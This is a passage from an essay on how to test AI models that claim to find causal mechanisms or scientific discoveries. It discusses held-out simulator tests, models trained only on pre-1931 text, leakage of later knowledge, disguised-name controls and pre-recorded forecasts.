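An experimenter with 20 types of mechanism can at least run a held-out mechanism test on each type in turn, training on the other 19. She should report the worst result as well as the average, since the average can be good even if the model fails completely on one type. This design replaces premise 3 with the weaker assumption that a new real mechanism differs from the simulated types about as much as they differ from one another. That assumption will be too optimistic if she chose all 20 from the same textbook.

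Worlds built by an independent team give a harder test, because the training team does not choose what is missing. Deng and colleagues ran one such test with SynTReN, a program other researchers built to imitate gene regulation. The broadly trained version of AVICI scored 65.4% on the simulated genes, down from 97.8% on familiar random curves, so it kept about a third of its advantage over guessing. This drop is evidence against relying on the original result. AVICI still scored slightly higher than the six traditional methods, which ranged from 36.8% to 64.6%, and this is some evidence that broad training helped.

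Researchers could run many more tests of this kind. Stith and colleagues describe three teams that have built their own simulators to train causal networks. Do-PFN's simulator draws random causal graphs and adds equations with noise. CausalPFN's takes variables from random neural networks, and CausalFM's uses another kind of neural network to generate clusters of variables. A researcher could train a network on each simulator and test it on the other two. Stith and colleagues say most published comparisons of these networks have used purely synthetic worlds, with different set-ups.

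But three simulators are a small sample. If a method passed on simulated worlds from three independent teams, the 95% upper limit on the share of teams whose worlds it would fail on would still be 63%. With 30 teams, the limit would be just under 10%. Even 30 teams may overlook the same things, since they read the same papers and simulate what current computers can handle.

### Models that stop in 1930

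Another design tests a model on real mechanisms that were discovered after its training data ends. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as proposing an "Einstein test", in which researchers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model for experiments of this kind, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The paper suggests testing whether such models can produce later inventions, such as the helicopter in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 patent, but reports no results for this. It does report how probable the model rated the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The ratings fell for events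 after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Later knowledge is hard to keep out of such a model. Levine and colleagues filtered the training text, but some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into the model. They also used modern AI systems to train it in conversation. A modern editor's introduction to an old book is enough to give away an answer, and one such leak could make a failure look like a discovery.

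An easier approach is to prompt a modern model to answer as if it had no information from after a given year, as some prompts in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) do. But the prompt does not remove what the model has learned, so later information may still influence its answer. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their field, so that a model is less likely to recognise them.

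An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much recognition can matter. A language model had to say which of two explanations had reinterpreted the evidence in three historical episodes and two invented ones. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48% with the names disguised, about the same as guessing. It still chose correctly between Einstein and Lorentz every time with the names disguised, perhaps because it recognised the physics. The sample is small, since the 60 trials were 12 repeats of five episodes, but the result is a good reason to distrust any historical test that doesn't disguise the names.

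To test a model's probabilities, researchers would need hypotheses that turned out false as well as ones that turned out true. Otherwise, a model that gave every hypothesis a high probability would get a perfect score. Researchers could list mechanisms that scientists proposed in documents from before 1931, ask the model for the probability of each, and check which ones later experiments confirmed. A list taken from modern histories would overrepresent successful ideas. Even a careful list might have only 300 entries. If the model gave all 300 very low probabilities and none proved true, the rule of three would support an upper limit of 1% on how often such mechanisms prove true, far above 1 in 10,000.

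### Recording the forecast first

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks tests on unsolved problems as the strongest, followed by tests with a cut-off date, then rediscovery of a known result. The testers should record the question, the information available, the system's configuration and any human help before anyone knows the answer, so that no later knowledge can leak into the test.

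A benchmark score also depends on what the testers count as success. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) presents a system that generates research questions from papers published before a fixed date and scores them by what scientists did in the next five years. This is a sensible way to measure whether a question interests scientists, but it would work poorly for neglected hazards, because a system that correctly identified a danger everyone else continued to ignore would get no credit.

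The best test for tanks would use real ones that factories have retired. A predictor could first give the probability that each tank will burst at 90 bar, based only on its records at lower pressures. Engineers could then fill the tanks with water and raise the pressure to 90 bar behind a blast wall. A tank full of water bursts much less violently than one full of gas. Each test would check for a mechanism that had never been triggered in the records. The results would support claims about similar tanks far better than any simulation could. To apply them to a catastrophe that no one can safely trigger, we would again have to assume that its mechanism is not much more common in that setting than among the retired tanks.
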